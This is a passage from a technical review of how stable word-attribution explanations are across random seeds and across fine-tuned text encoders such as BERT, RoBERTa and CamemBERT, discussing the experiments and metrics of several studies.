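The average overlap over all 16 rows is 74 for DistilBERT, 66 for DistilRoBERTa, 63 for BERT and 54 for RoBERTa. Each distilled model is about 11 points above the model it came from, and each BERT model is about 8 points above its RoBERTa counterpart. This suggests that both distillation and pretraining affect the overlap, but the distilled models also have half as many layers, and the experiment can't separate the effect of distillation from that of having fewer layers.

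The size of the gap depends heavily on the attribution method. With Integrated Gradients, the average overlap across the four datasets ranges from 40 for RoBERTa to 74 for DistilBERT, while with KernelSHAP it ranges only from 60 to 70. The average overlap also rises with dataset size, from 59 on the headlines to 62 on SST-2, 65 on IMDB and 71 on Bios. This may be a coincidence, since there are only four datasets and they also differ in text length and number of labels.

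Zafar and colleagues either froze the whole encoder or trained only its last two layers, whichever gave better validation accuracy, and they don't say which they chose for each model. If they froze DistilBERT and trained part of RoBERTa, RoBERTa's two runs had more room to diverge, and some of the gap would come from the training setup. Freezing most of the network probably also raises all the figures compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which changes every layer.

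Each figure also comes from a single pair of runs. Averaging over many texts makes it fairly precise for those two models, but a third run could have given a different result. Bogaert and colleagues later trained 200 models to deal with this problem.

### Overlap with an untrained model

Zafar and colleagues also tested whether explanations depend on training. They took the first trained model, reset the layers above the encoder to random values, and compared the explanations of this "untrained" model with those of the original. One would expect the original to agree much more closely with the second trained run than with the untrained model. The averages over all datasets and encoders were:

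| Method | Two trained runs | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

KernelSHAP behaves roughly as expected, but gradient saliency hardly distinguishes a trained classifier from an untrained one. In eight of the 16 gradient saliency cases, the trained model's top 25% of tokens overlapped at least as much with the untrained model's as with the second trained run's. Results were similar when Zafar and colleagues used the top 10%.

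The chain rule suggests a reason. Let $h$ be the averaged vector that the encoder passes to the classifier, $J_i$ the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to the embedding of token $i$, and $g$ the gradient of the model's score with respect to $h$. The gradient saliency of the token is then

$$s_i = \lVert J_i^{\top} g \rVert_2$$

Resetting the classifier changes $g$, but $g$ is the same for every token in the text, and $J_i$ depends only on the encoder. If $g$ points in a random direction, the expected value of $s_i^2$ is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of $J_i$. The ranking then mostly reflects how strongly each token affects the encoder's output, whatever the label.

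SHAP instead measures how the score changes when tokens are absent. For a small change $\Delta h$ in the encoder's output, the score changes by about $g \cdot \Delta h$, which can be positive, negative or zero depending on the direction of $g$. A new classifier can therefore reorder the tokens completely. In this experiment, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients also used the length of each token's vector of scores. This removes the sign, which may explain why they behave more like gradient saliency.

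*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) reports a similar difference between gradients and SHAP in a comparison of explanations before and after re-randomising only the last layer of a network. The rank correlation was 0.30 for both gradients and Integrated Gradients, and 0.11 for SHAP. But it was 0.49 for leave-one-out, so a new classifier doesn't greatly change the explanations from every method that removes parts of the input.

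This matters for comparing BERT with RoBERTa, which Zafar and colleagues did not do. Two runs of BERT share most of their weights, so their gradient scores may agree largely because the same encoder reacts to the same tokens. BERT and RoBERTa share no weights, so if their gradient scores agree less than those of two BERT runs, the reason may simply be that the encoders react differently to words in general, even if fine-tuning taught both the same things about film reviews.

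### How untrained the untrained model is

Some overlap with an untrained model's explanations is acceptable. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a randomly initialised network can already contain useful structure, so its explanations may be informative. It would be wrong, however, for an explanation to stay the same regardless of the model.

The untrained models in this experiment probably contained a good deal of information about the task. IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so a model with no information about the task should be right about half the time. The untrained BERT was right 27% of the time and the untrained DistilBERT 20%. Reversing their answers would raise these accuracies to 73% and 80%. The encoders seem to have separated positive from negative reviews, and the random classifiers seem to have swapped the labels by chance.

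The pattern is even clearer in *More Than Words*, where Zafar and colleagues repeated the test on Wikipedia articles written in a promotional or neutral tone. The untrained DistilRoBERTa was 94% accurate, close to the trained model's 96%. They treated this as an exception because five other seeds gave 6%, 28%, 49%, 29% and 71%. But the model with 6% accuracy separates the two classes just as well, since swapping its labels would make it 94% accurate.

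High overlap with such a model is therefore weaker evidence against gradient saliency than it first appears, because some of the overlap may come from information about the task already in the encoder. The same applies to the erasure test, in which rankings from an untrained BERT beat a random order on SST-2. That model's accuracy was 21%, far below chance, so its rankings may have reflected some information about sentiment.

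Reversed labels could also lower the SHAP overlap artificially. If "superb" counts towards a positive label in the trained model and against it in the untrained one, SHAP would place it at opposite ends of the two rankings, while the reversal wouldn't affect gradient saliency. One case suggests that reversed labels aren't the main reason for the low overlap. The untrained DistilRoBERTa on SST-2 was 80% accurate, so its labels weren't reversed, and its SHAP overlap with the trained model was 33. That is higher than for the other three encoders on SST-2, but far below the 62 between the two trained runs.

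In the SHAP average for RoBERTa on IMDB, the overlap between the trained and untrained models was an oddly high 85, compared with 50 between the two trained runs. The other 15 values range from 14 to 45. Zafar and colleagues report that one untrained IMDB model always predicted the same class, and attribute this to its particular starting weights. They name DistilBERT in the text, but their tables suggest it was RoBERTa, which had 51% accuracy and almost never changed its label even when every token was deleted.

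But a constant label doesn't explain the overlap. If the model's score were constant too, the SHAP values would all be close to zero, and their order should match the trained model's only by chance. If the score varied, it is still unclear why a random classifier would match the trained one better than a second trained classifier does. Excluding this case lowers the SHAP average from 29 to about 25.

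The Bios figures for the untrained models are also less certain than the others. The comparison includes only texts that both models label the same way, and the untrained models picked the right profession out of 28 only 1% to 3% of the time. Each of these averages may therefore cover only a few dozen biographies.

### Whether the method or the model is at fault

Zafar and colleagues conclude that the attribution methods fail the test comparing models with different starting weights. They reason that two models with nearly identical predictions are almost functionally equivalent, so they should have the same explanations.

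Their Integrated Gradients results lead to a different conclusion, that the two RoBERTa runs on IMDB compute different functions even though they agree on 97% of the labels. The runs have an overlap of 36, but training did not change the embeddings here, so by implementation invariance their scores would have been identical if they computed the same function. The method may still exaggerate the difference, because a slight change in the function can reorder tokens with nearly equal scores.

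Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, make a related argument about explanations that change when someone rewords the input. They note that a shared label is weak evidence of shared reasoning, since two-way classifiers that reason at random still agree half the time. To test this without an attribution method, they trained a model that selects about 20% of the words and then classifies the text from those words alone. They then searched for rewordings that kept the meaning and the predicted label but made the model select completely different words. With 10% of the words changed, they found one for 32% of SST-2 sentences.

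That experiment changes the text and keeps the model the same, but the argument also applies to two training runs. This argument counts against the assumption in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* that accurate models from one checkpoint use comparable features. Neither result shows how much of the disagreement between seeds comes from the models and how much from the attribution method.

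One of several causes Zafar and colleagues suggest is redundancy, where each run may rely on different words of praise in the same review. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the encoders differ, since all four read the same texts. The average overlap was also slightly higher on IMDB's full reviews than on SST-2's single sentences, although one might expect longer texts to have more redundancy and therefore less overlap. The relative cutoff could hide this effect, because the top quarter of a long review has room for many words of praise.

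Another suggestion is that texts with missing words are too unlike the training data. That could affect KernelSHAP, but gradient saliency doesn't remove any words, and its average overlap between trained runs was almost the same, 68 compared with 65 for KernelSHAP. Zafar and colleagues also mention earlier findings that networks can remain very confident when most of their input is removed. Their experiments don't test any of these explanations directly.

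### Other tests with a few training runs

*On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* reports higher agreement. Wu and Ong fine-tuned all of BERT twice on each of four sentiment datasets and compared the scores with Pearson correlation. For gradient saliency, the correlation was 0.91 on short film reviews and 0.81 on IMDB. Across all datasets and four methods, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, and they concluded that the starting weights have only a limited effect. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results above, since Pearson correlation depends mainly on the few highest-scoring words. Wu and Ong found lower agreement on longer texts, which fits the redundancy explanation better than the Jaccard figures do.

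The highest agreement comes from Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on SST-2 with five seeds and ranked the tokens of ten sentences by the average attention each token received. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.956 after one pass through the data and 0.965 after three, but 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs had an unstable order, including the pair "not" and "bad". The high correlation is weak evidence that the models reach their predictions in the same way, because average attention doesn't depend on the classifier and fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights only slightly. Caraker and colleagues call the result preliminary.

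*More Than Words* raises a problem with the KernelSHAP figures. Zafar and colleagues ran the method ten times on the same model and text, with either tokens or sentences as units. On IMDB, the median overlap between repeated runs was 62 points higher with sentences than with tokens for BERT, and 67 points higher for RoBERTa. Overlap can't exceed 100, so the overlap with tokens for a typical review was at most 38 for BERT and 33 for RoBERTa. Yet in the earlier paper, two different BERT models had an average overlap of 68, and two different RoBERTa models had an average of 50.

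It would be strange for two models to agree better with each other than one model agrees with itself. This could happen if the earlier experiment used the same random subsets of words for both models, because the sampling errors would be similar and partly cancel out. In that case, an analyst who retrains the model and also draws new subsets should expect much lower agreement than the table shows.

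In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) repeated both tests with four initialisations, which gives six pairs of trained models. They used scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. For BERT, the Jaccard overlap of the top 25% ranged from 33 to 44 across the six pairs and averaged 36, while overlap with an untrained model ranged from 16 to 27. For the larger version of RoBERTa, overlap across the six pairs ranged from 30 to 48 and averaged 40.

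These values are much lower than most in the 2021 table, but the attribution method is different, and Li and colleagues appear to have trained the whole encoder. The spread is more informative, because pairs of the same encoder differed by up to 18 points. The choice of runs could therefore explain many of the smaller gaps between encoders in the 2021 table, though the 46-point gap between DistilBERT and RoBERTa for Integrated Gradients on IMDB is harder to explain this way. RoBERTa's average is also slightly higher here, contrary to the 2021 ordering, although this model was larger than the one used in 2021.

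Li and colleagues then changed the training by penalising large gradients, slightly perturbing the inputs, and pushing the model's attention towards its Integrated Gradients scores. Agreement rose for all six pairs of both encoders, from an average of 36 to 49 for BERT and from 40 to 54 for RoBERTa, while overlap with the untrained model barely changed. Since the attribution method stayed the same, at least some of the original disagreement depended on how the models were trained. Part of the improvement may be specific to scaled attention, because the training acted directly on the attention used to compute its scores.

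## One model fine-tuned two hundred times

In their first experiment, Bogaert and colleagues at UCLouvain in Belgium fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French encoder with RoBERTa's architecture, to separate news reports from opinion pieces. To avoid relying on a few training runs, they trained it 200 times on the same 8,000 articles from the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, changing only the random seed. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which is deterministic.

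The models were between 93.1% and 96.6% accurate on 1,000 test articles. To rule out poorly trained models as the cause of any disagreement, the group looked for a subset whose best accuracy $a$ and worst accuracy $b$ do not differ significantly. With $n$ test texts and $p = (a+b)/2$, they required

$$z = \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}} < 1.96$$

The 100 most accurate models ranged from 95.4% to 96.6%, which gives $z = 1.94$. The usual test for two proportions uses $2/n$ instead of $1/n$ and would give 1.37, so the criterion is fairly strict. It shows only that 1,000 articles are too few to tell the best model from the worst, not that the models are equally good.

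For two news texts of about 50 tokens, explanations from different models correlated at 0.15 and 0.39. Keeping only the 100 most accurate models made little difference (0.15 and 0.42). On a text about a parliamentary motion, two of the models gave most weight to punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while a third emphasised "parties", "government" and "European Union". An analyst who had trained only the third model might conclude that political actors mark a text as news.

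Bogaert and colleagues therefore argue that explaining a single model is not enough and may be arbitrary, and they want researchers to describe the whole distribution of explanations.

Some of the content was stable, however. The group averaged each word's relevance over the test articles and kept the words that ranked in the top hundred for at least five of ten models. The news list included days of the week, "according to" and verbs that introduce quotations. The opinion list included "in short", "disaster" and the exclamation mark. The group used such patterns to add nine features to a simple logistic regression that already had 19 linguistic features. The regression's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.6% on articles from a different newspaper, *Le Soir*, but only from 88.9% to 89.6% on RTBF articles, which was not significant. The pooled lists therefore contained information about news and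 opinion writing that held beyond the training data, although they also included "parking" and "Flemish", which look like quirks of the dataset. This supports the view that explanations describe the task, but only when averaged over many texts and several models.

### Correlation with the average explanation

To compare 100 explanations at once, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, propose correlating each one with an average. Let $a_s$ be the list of word scores from model $s$, and $\bar a_{-s}$ the average of the lists from the other models. In the leave-one-out form that the group uses in its later work, the measure is

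$$\mathrm{MCWME} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} \mathrm{corr}\big(a_s,\ \bar a_{-s}\big)$$

where $m$ is the number of models and corr is the Pearson correlation. The abbreviation stands for "mean correlation with mean explanation". Identical explanations give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

The group had first tried a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the variance, across words, of the average explanation, and the noise is the variance of a word's score across models, averaged over the words. This ratio can stay the same even when agreement between the models changes. Suppose one model scores four words 5, 6, 7 and 8, and another scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both rank the words identically. Swapping the last two scores between the models gives 5, 6, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 7, 8. The average explanation is still 3, 4, 5, 6, and each word's two scores are as far apart as before, so the ratio stays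 at 0.31. But the correlation between the two models falls from 1 to −0.81.

The ratio also counts estimation error in the average explanation as signal, and it goes to infinity as the noise approaches zero. Averaging the noise over words hides which words cause it. Correlation misses any constant difference between two models' scores, because adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change it. Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend looking at plots of the individual word scores as well.

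Values of this measure are higher than the correlations between pairs of models reported so far. An average over many models has little run-specific variation left in it, so a single explanation correlates better with the average than with another single explanation. If every pair of models correlates at $r$ and their scores have the same spread, the correlation of one model with the average of $M$ others is

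$$\frac{r\sqrt{M}}{\sqrt{1+(M-1)r}}$$

which approaches $\sqrt{r}$ as $M$ grows. With 99 other models, $r = 0.5$ gives 0.70 and $r = 0.25$ gives 0.49. An agreement of 0.7 on this scale thus means that two individual models correlate at only about 0.5.

### Sentences with one decisive name

*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* uses this measure to test whether agreement depends on the texts and the task. In the simplest task, the two classes contain the same ten-word English sentences, except that one class has "John" where the other has "James". The group fine-tuned RoBERTa and kept 100 models, all 100% accurate. The models' explanations agreed almost perfectly on each of 80 test sentences.

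In *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, a master's thesis from the same group, Loncour (2025) reports that every model gave the name the highest score in all 100 sentences he checked. The classes differ only in the name, so the top of the ranking clearly describes the task here. Layer-wise relevance propagation therefore does not produce unstable explanations for every task.

Shuffling the words in both the training and test sentences lowered agreement slightly, and the difference was significant for 79 of the 80 sentences. This is surprising because word order does not affect the label. The group's explanation is that the encoder still computes relations between words and that the attribution method picks these up. Bogaert (2025) reports in *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers* that adding a full stop to the end of every sentence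 also reduced agreement. The last word, whose score included the full stop's, then received more relevance.

Agreement also fell when Loncour lengthened the texts from 10 to 50 words. He paired long and short texts at random, and the confidence intervals overlapped in only 12 of 100 pairs. In the long text he examined closely, every model still ranked the name first. The variation came from the small scores of the other words, so an analyst who reports only the top word would not notice it.

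### A class marked by a missing word

Agreement fell much further when the group kept "John" in one class and replaced it with a random common word in the other. The models could still classify perfectly by checking whether "John" was present. But an attribution method can only score words that are in the text, so there should be nothing to highlight in the second class. Agreement in that class was around 0.7.

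Unrelated explanations would give about 0, so the models' explanations still had a good deal in common. Words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replacement tended to have the highest average scores. Loncour found that the replacement word itself received the most relevance in the average explanations. A random word often makes the sentence ungrammatical, as in "be is going to the beach tomorrow". This marks the class, and the models seem to have learned to notice it.

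To remove that clue, Loncour deleted the name from 50-word texts without replacing it. Agreement averaged about 0.6 and never fell below about 0.45. The deletion makes the texts one word shorter, which is also a clue, but he considers it negligible because token counts vary widely in both classes.

The models agreed moderately on texts in which no word identified the class, so some agreement probably comes from the shared encoder, for example from how it treats the first and last words. A retraining baseline of 0.6 or 0.7 on this scale is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the ranking reflects the task.

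### Scientific abstracts and news articles

The group also compared two real tasks, classifying abstracts as astrophysics or mathematics, with 5,000 of each, and classifying the French articles as news or opinion. Average accuracy was 99.8% on the abstracts and around 96% on the articles, and explanations agreed significantly more on the abstracts. The group suggests that the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, while telling news from opinion depends more on relations between words.

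They concede that the length or language of the texts may also contribute to the gap. The abstracts averaged 148 tokens and the articles 339, and Loncour's experiment shows that length alone can lower agreement. Language is also confounded with the choice of model, because the group used RoBERTa for the English abstracts and CamemBERT for the French articles. The two encoders share an architecture, but some of the gap may come from their being pretrained on different text.

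Loncour made a better-controlled comparison of news and opinion articles with French film reviews from AlloCiné, using CamemBERT for both and limiting the texts to 50 words. He concluded that the difficulty of a task is unrelated to the stability of its explanations. The missing-name task supports this, since the models were perfectly accurate but their explanations varied. This weakens one argument in the 2026 paper, which treats the higher accuracy on abstracts as support for its account of the difference. Distinctive vocabulary could still be the cause, because a task can be easy without having words that determine the label. Bogaert's thesis leaves the cause open.

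Good evidence that the task itself affects agreement comes mainly from the experiments with names. The encoder, training settings and nearly all the words stayed the same, but agreement fell from almost 1 to about 0.7 when what separated the classes changed. A single retraining baseline for BERT or RoBERTa therefore means little. A study that compares encoders on film reviews needs a baseline from film reviews, preferably from the same texts.

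### Human readers and models

Disagreement between models might be less troubling if people who agree on a label also justify it differently. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, tested this with 42 French-speaking annotators and 100 CamemBERT models that differed only in seed. Twenty-six journalism students labelled 60 excerpts from Belgian news and opinion articles. All 26 agreed on the label for 16 excerpts, from which the researchers randomly chose five news and five opinion excerpts. Another 16 people then annotated those ten. Annotators highlighted the words behind their decision in three colours, which the researchers converted to scores of 0.33, 0.66 and 1. Words that weren't highlighted scored 0.

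All 100 models gave the same label to eight of the ten excerpts. For one opinion piece, 43 models gave the label opinion and 57 gave news, although all 42 people called it opinion. The selection favoured excerpts that people find clear, so this isn't a fair comparison of how well people and models label text. The researchers used only explanations that accompanied a correct label.

People agreed more than the models did when the researchers counted only the top word of each explanation, but the models generally agreed more when they counted all the words. The models' agreement rose steadily as the researchers included more words, levelling off at about 20 words for opinion pieces and 60 for news. The excerpts were only 69 to 129 tokens long, so much of the agreement on news came from words well below the top of the ranking. This is a problem for an analyst who publishes a list of the most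 important words, because the models agree less on those words than on the full ranking.

The models agreed less on opinion pieces than on news, whereas people were slightly more consistent on opinion pieces. With all words included, the models' agreement levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. By the formula above, 0.4 to 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2 between two individual models. Length is unlikely to explain the models' lower agreement on opinion, because these excerpts were all short, even though full opinion articles in the original RTBF corpus are about twice as long as news articles.

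People and models often gave weight to different words. In one opinion piece, annotators highlighted judgemental verbs such as "mock" and "worry", while the models gave more weight to connectives such as "however" and "because" and to the first and last tokens of sentences. On the excerpt that split the models, the 43 that predicted opinion and the 57 that predicted news had almost no top words in common. Among the 43, the most consistent top word was "raison" (from a phrase meaning "to be right to"), which people also considered the most important.

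Part of the contrast between people and models comes from the format. People highlight whole phrases and leave most of the text blank, while the attribution method gives every token its own score. Bogaert and colleagues sorted the models' scores into four levels, with as many words at each level as the annotators had used. Agreement then rose for the top word and fell for the full explanation, moving closer to the human figures in both cases. They warn that this may be partly an artefact, since coarse categories create ties, which can raise correlations even if the explanations haven't changed.

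The study covers ten texts, one encoder and one attribution method, so its figures for news and opinion may not hold more widely. A two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which places similar explanations close together, showed no clear clusters. This is some evidence that an average explanation does not hide several distinct groups of models, although such a plot can miss groups. The differences between seeds look more like continuous variation than a few fixed strategies.

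### Sources of the variation

Training less of the network can reduce the variation. Bogaert's thesis compares fully fine-tuned CamemBERT models with frozen ones, in which only the classification layers were trainable. Both types averaged 96.0% accuracy on news and opinion articles. Agreement among the fully fine-tuned models was about 0.5 on long texts and 0.7 on short ones, and agreement among the frozen models was higher on both. In an earlier example with a 51-word text, the top seven words from each of 100 frozen models included only ten different words, while the fully fine-tuned models' top sevens covered most of the text.

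Zafar and colleagues froze all or most of each encoder, so this supports the suspicion that their overlap figures are higher than ordinary fine-tuning would give. Bogaert cautions that freezing hides the problem more than it solves it, because pretraining is also partly random and a frozen encoder keeps the result of a single pretraining run. Averaging over seeds does not remove the influence of the training procedure either, since frozen and fine-tuned models gave more relevance to different words on average. In one news item, frozen models gave more relevance to "police" and "charged", while fine-tuned models gave more to "according to the journalists".

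The Louvain experiments vary starting weights, data order and dropout together. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separate these three sources, but for tables and images instead of text. They used a small network with two hidden layers on three tabular datasets and a 20-layer network on two image datasets. For each dataset and training batch size, they trained 100 models that differed only in starting weights, 100 only in data order, 100 only in dropout, and 100 in all three. They then measured what share of the top 5% to 25% of features two models had in common when both predicted the same class.

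On the tabular data, changing the starting weights generally lowered the overlap most, and changing everything at once had a similar effect. Models that differed only in data order or dropout agreed more. The pattern was similar for all four attribution methods. On images, the differences between the three sources were much smaller, but Apicella and colleagues can't tell whether the data or the network caused this, because they didn't train both networks on the same datasets.

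The result for starting weights may not carry over to BERT or RoBERTa. Apicella and colleagues varied the starting weights of the whole network, whereas fine-tuning randomises only the new layers, so data order and dropout could matter relatively more.

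## Different encoders on the same data, and what distillation passes on

No published study appears to measure how closely word rankings from BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa agree after fine-tuning on the same dataset. Some studies have produced the explanations needed for this comparison but did not compare them. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), for example, tests a new attribution method on all three encoders, but scores each model's explanations separately for faithfulness. The remaining evidence is indirect because it comes from studies that compare other pairs of models or measure something other than agreement between models.

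### All three encoders, each compared with itself

Sakib and colleagues come closest in their choice of models and data. Their stability score takes two different texts with the same label, explains both with the same model, and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists of SHAP values, $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The averages over pairs of test texts were:

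| | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.110 | 0.006 | 0.200 |
| IMDB | 0.149 | 0.012 | 0.189 |

The score doesn't involve comparing two models, so it can't show whether BERT and RoBERTa rely on the same words. It also ranks the encoders in roughly the reverse of their order under retraining, where Zafar and colleagues found DistilBERT's explanations the most repeatable and RoBERTa's usually the least. Evidently, an encoder that is consistent by one of these measures may not be consistent by the other.

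The score is hard to interpret even as a measure of a single model, because two reviews contain different words and the paper gives no rule for matching them. If the score compares tokens by position, "A superb film" and "The acting is superb" would have a similarity of zero when "superb" receives all the attribution in both, because the word comes second in one and fourth in the other. The score would then mostly reflect where in a text the high values fall.

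The SHAP values themselves are also in some doubt, since they come from only 100 model evaluations per text. On SST-2, masking the five top-ranked features lowered the model's confidence by about 2 percentage points for BERT and by about half a point or less for the other two. One would expect much larger drops for short sentences about films. Either SHAP missed the words that mattered, or the classifiers hardly responded to the text.

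*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) also compares each model with itself, before and after small changes to the text. With leave-one-out scores, the average Jaccard overlap of the top five words across three datasets was 0.62 for BERT and 0.60 for RoBERTa. The two encoders are about equally sensitive to such changes, but their top five words could still differ.

### Preferences that don't come from the task

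An encoder may favour certain words or positions whatever the task, which would lower its agreement with other encoders. *Explanation Bias is a Product* looks for such preferences in BERT and ModernBERT, a larger encoder from 2024 with a newer design and more varied pretraining data.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok built three artificial datasets, each with 8,000 training texts of 20 tokens. One mixes "table", "the" and full stops at random, another mixes full stops and commas, and the third shuffles a set of different punctuation marks. The labels are random, so no word or position carries information about the class, and the trained models performed at chance. They fine-tuned each encoder with ten seeds and explained the predictions with six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and gradients and Integrated Gradients, each with and without an extra multiplication by the input. For every text, they recorded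 only the highest-scoring token.

Without any preference, that token should be equally likely to fall at each of the 20 positions. The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how far the observed distribution $P$ is from this uniform distribution $U$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,U)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i U_i\log_2\frac{U_i}{M_i}},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+U)$$

A value of 0 means no preference, and always choosing the first of 20 tokens would give 0.92. The same measure works for preferences between words. Averaged over the six methods, the distances were:

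| Dataset | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stop, comma | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Shuffled punctuation | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT has weaker position preferences than BERT on two datasets and stronger word preferences on all three. Kamp and colleagues had speculated that its position preferences would be weaker because it represents the relative positions of tokens, while BERT learns a separate vector for each position. The experiment can't confirm that this is the cause, since the two models also differ in size and pretraining. DistilBERT and RoBERTa learn position vectors as BERT does, so this difference would not distinguish the three models.

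The attribution method can matter more than the encoder. On full stops and commas, plain gradients had position distances of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients. On shuffled punctuation the encoder mattered more, with distances between 0.23 and 0.44 for BERT and between 0.03 and 0.10 for ModernBERT, depending on the method.

The seed also had a clear effect. The average distance between the position preferences of two runs was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, more than sampling noise would produce. The average distances between two methods were smaller, at about 0.19 and 0.17, but they were calculated after pooling all ten runs, which smooths out some of the differences. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the seed matters more than the method.

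The paper doesn't report the distance between BERT and ModernBERT. Both average 0.31 on full stops and commas, but one could give more weight to the start of the text and the other to the end. The results therefore show that encoder, method and seed all contribute to disagreement, but not how much of the disagreement between two encoders each one explains.

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained the models to recognise sentences that state a cause and effect. Each text joined three causal or three non-causal sentences, and each set of three appeared in all six possible orders. If a model has no position preferences, its top word should fall in each of the three positions a third of the time. Both encoders solved this task almost perfectly (F1 above 0.98), and the distances between seeds fell to 0.03–0.15, though three possible positions allow smaller differences than 20.

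BERT leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts, which contain no causal words. ModernBERT was nearly neutral on those texts, with distances of 0.01 to 0.03. On causal texts, its distance depended on the method, from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with SHAP. For BERT, LIME mostly picked out causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken". For ModernBERT, Integrated Gradients picked out causal verbs, punctuation, and topic words such as "climate". This comparison changes both the encoder and the method, so we can't tell which is responsible for the difference.

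BERT's stronger preference in texts without a causal signal is consistent with the Louvain experiments, where explanations agreed less when no word marked the class. Explanations from two encoders may likewise agree when a review has one decisive word and diverge when the cues are weaker.

### Two detectors of biased news

*Explaining News Bias Detection* compares SHAP explanations from two classifiers fine-tuned on BABE, a collection of news sentences that experts labelled as biased or unbiased. The papers that introduced the classifiers suggest that they differ only in training, although *Explaining News Bias Detection* presents them as different architectures. In *To Bias or Not to Bias*, Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base directly on BABE to make bias-detector. In *A Domain-adaptive Pre-training Approach for Language Bias Detection in News*, Krieger, Spinde and colleagues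 (2022) made DA-RoBERTa by first training RoBERTa-base to tell biased Wikipedia sentences from their neutral rewrites, using 180,000 pairs, and then fine-tuning it on BABE.

DA-RoBERTa probably started from RoBERTa, as Krieger and colleagues, who built it, report in describing its English pretraining data. Ghosh and colleagues instead write that it started from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model with a different vocabulary. If Krieger and colleagues are right, the two detectors share an architecture, a tokeniser and their original pretraining. They differ in one extra round of supervised training, in settings such as the learning rate, and probably in seed.

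Both models rely mainly on evaluative and emotional language. The top ten words for bias-detector include "boasted" and "bloated", and those for DA-RoBERTa include "heartlessness" and "flippantly". Both lists include "dubious", "antisemitic" and "lashed". If they share no other words, their Jaccard overlap is 3/17, or 18%.

That would be a low figure, but Ghosh drew a separate sample of sentences for each model. Each sample had up to 100 correctly flagged sentences, up to 100 correctly cleared ones, and all the false alarms. "Heartlessness" can appear on a model's list only if it occurs in that model's sample. The ranking also uses a word's average score per occurrence, so a word that occurs once can come first. The low overlap could therefore be due to the sampling as much as to the models.

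When bias-detector wrongly flagged a sentence, its top words were as evaluative as in its correct detections, while DA-RoBERTa's false alarms seemed to depend more on function words and expressions of time. But DA-RoBERTa had only 12 false alarms, compared with 37 for bias-detector, and a list of the 100 highest-scoring words from 12 sentences has to include many function words, whatever the model relied on.

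The models also disagree on labels fairly often. The published scores imply a test set of 1,000 sentences, and the significance test implies that the models labelled 137 of them differently. Their 86% agreement is slightly below the 88% to 98% that Zafar and colleagues found between two runs of one encoder on other datasets. The study includes only one run of each detector, so some of the differences in labels and explanations may come from the random seed.

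### Separating the possible causes

If BERT and RoBERTa disagree, the cause could be the tokeniser, the pretraining text or the pretraining objective. If BERT and DistilBERT disagree, it could be depth or distillation. Comparisons with DA-RoBERTa and with a six-layer BERT that Turc and colleagues released in 2019 would help to separate these causes. The six-layer BERT has the same depth as DistilBERT and about as many parameters, but it was pretrained without a teacher.

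| Comparison | Tokeniser | Pretraining | Layers | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa | different | different text and objective | 12 and 12 | neither |
| RoBERTa and DA-RoBERTa | same | extra labelled sentences for one | 12 and 12 | neither |
| BERT and DistilBERT | same | same text, different objective | 12 and 6 | DistilBERT only |
| BERT and six-layer BERT | same | same text and objective | 12 and 6 | neither |
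| Six-layer BERT and DistilBERT | same | same text, different objective | 6 and 6 | DistilBERT only |

A study could easily check part of the tokeniser's effect by computing agreement only over words that both tokenisers keep whole. If the gap between BERT and RoBERTa shrank, word splitting would explain some of it. The study should check capitalised words separately, because the most common version of BERT converts all text to lower case, while RoBERTa distinguishes "Great" from "great". These checks would not account for the tokeniser's influence on pretraining. Measuring that would require pretraining the same encoder twice with different vocabularies.

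Existing models would allow a better test of pretraining's effect than the BABE comparison. Krieger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on BABE, with and without the Wikipedia sentences. The four models have similar F1 scores, 0.789 and 0.809 for BERT and 0.799 and 0.814 for RoBERTa. Comparing attributions on the same sentences across all four, with several seeds of each, would show whether the extra training changes an attribution ranking more or less than replacing the encoder does.

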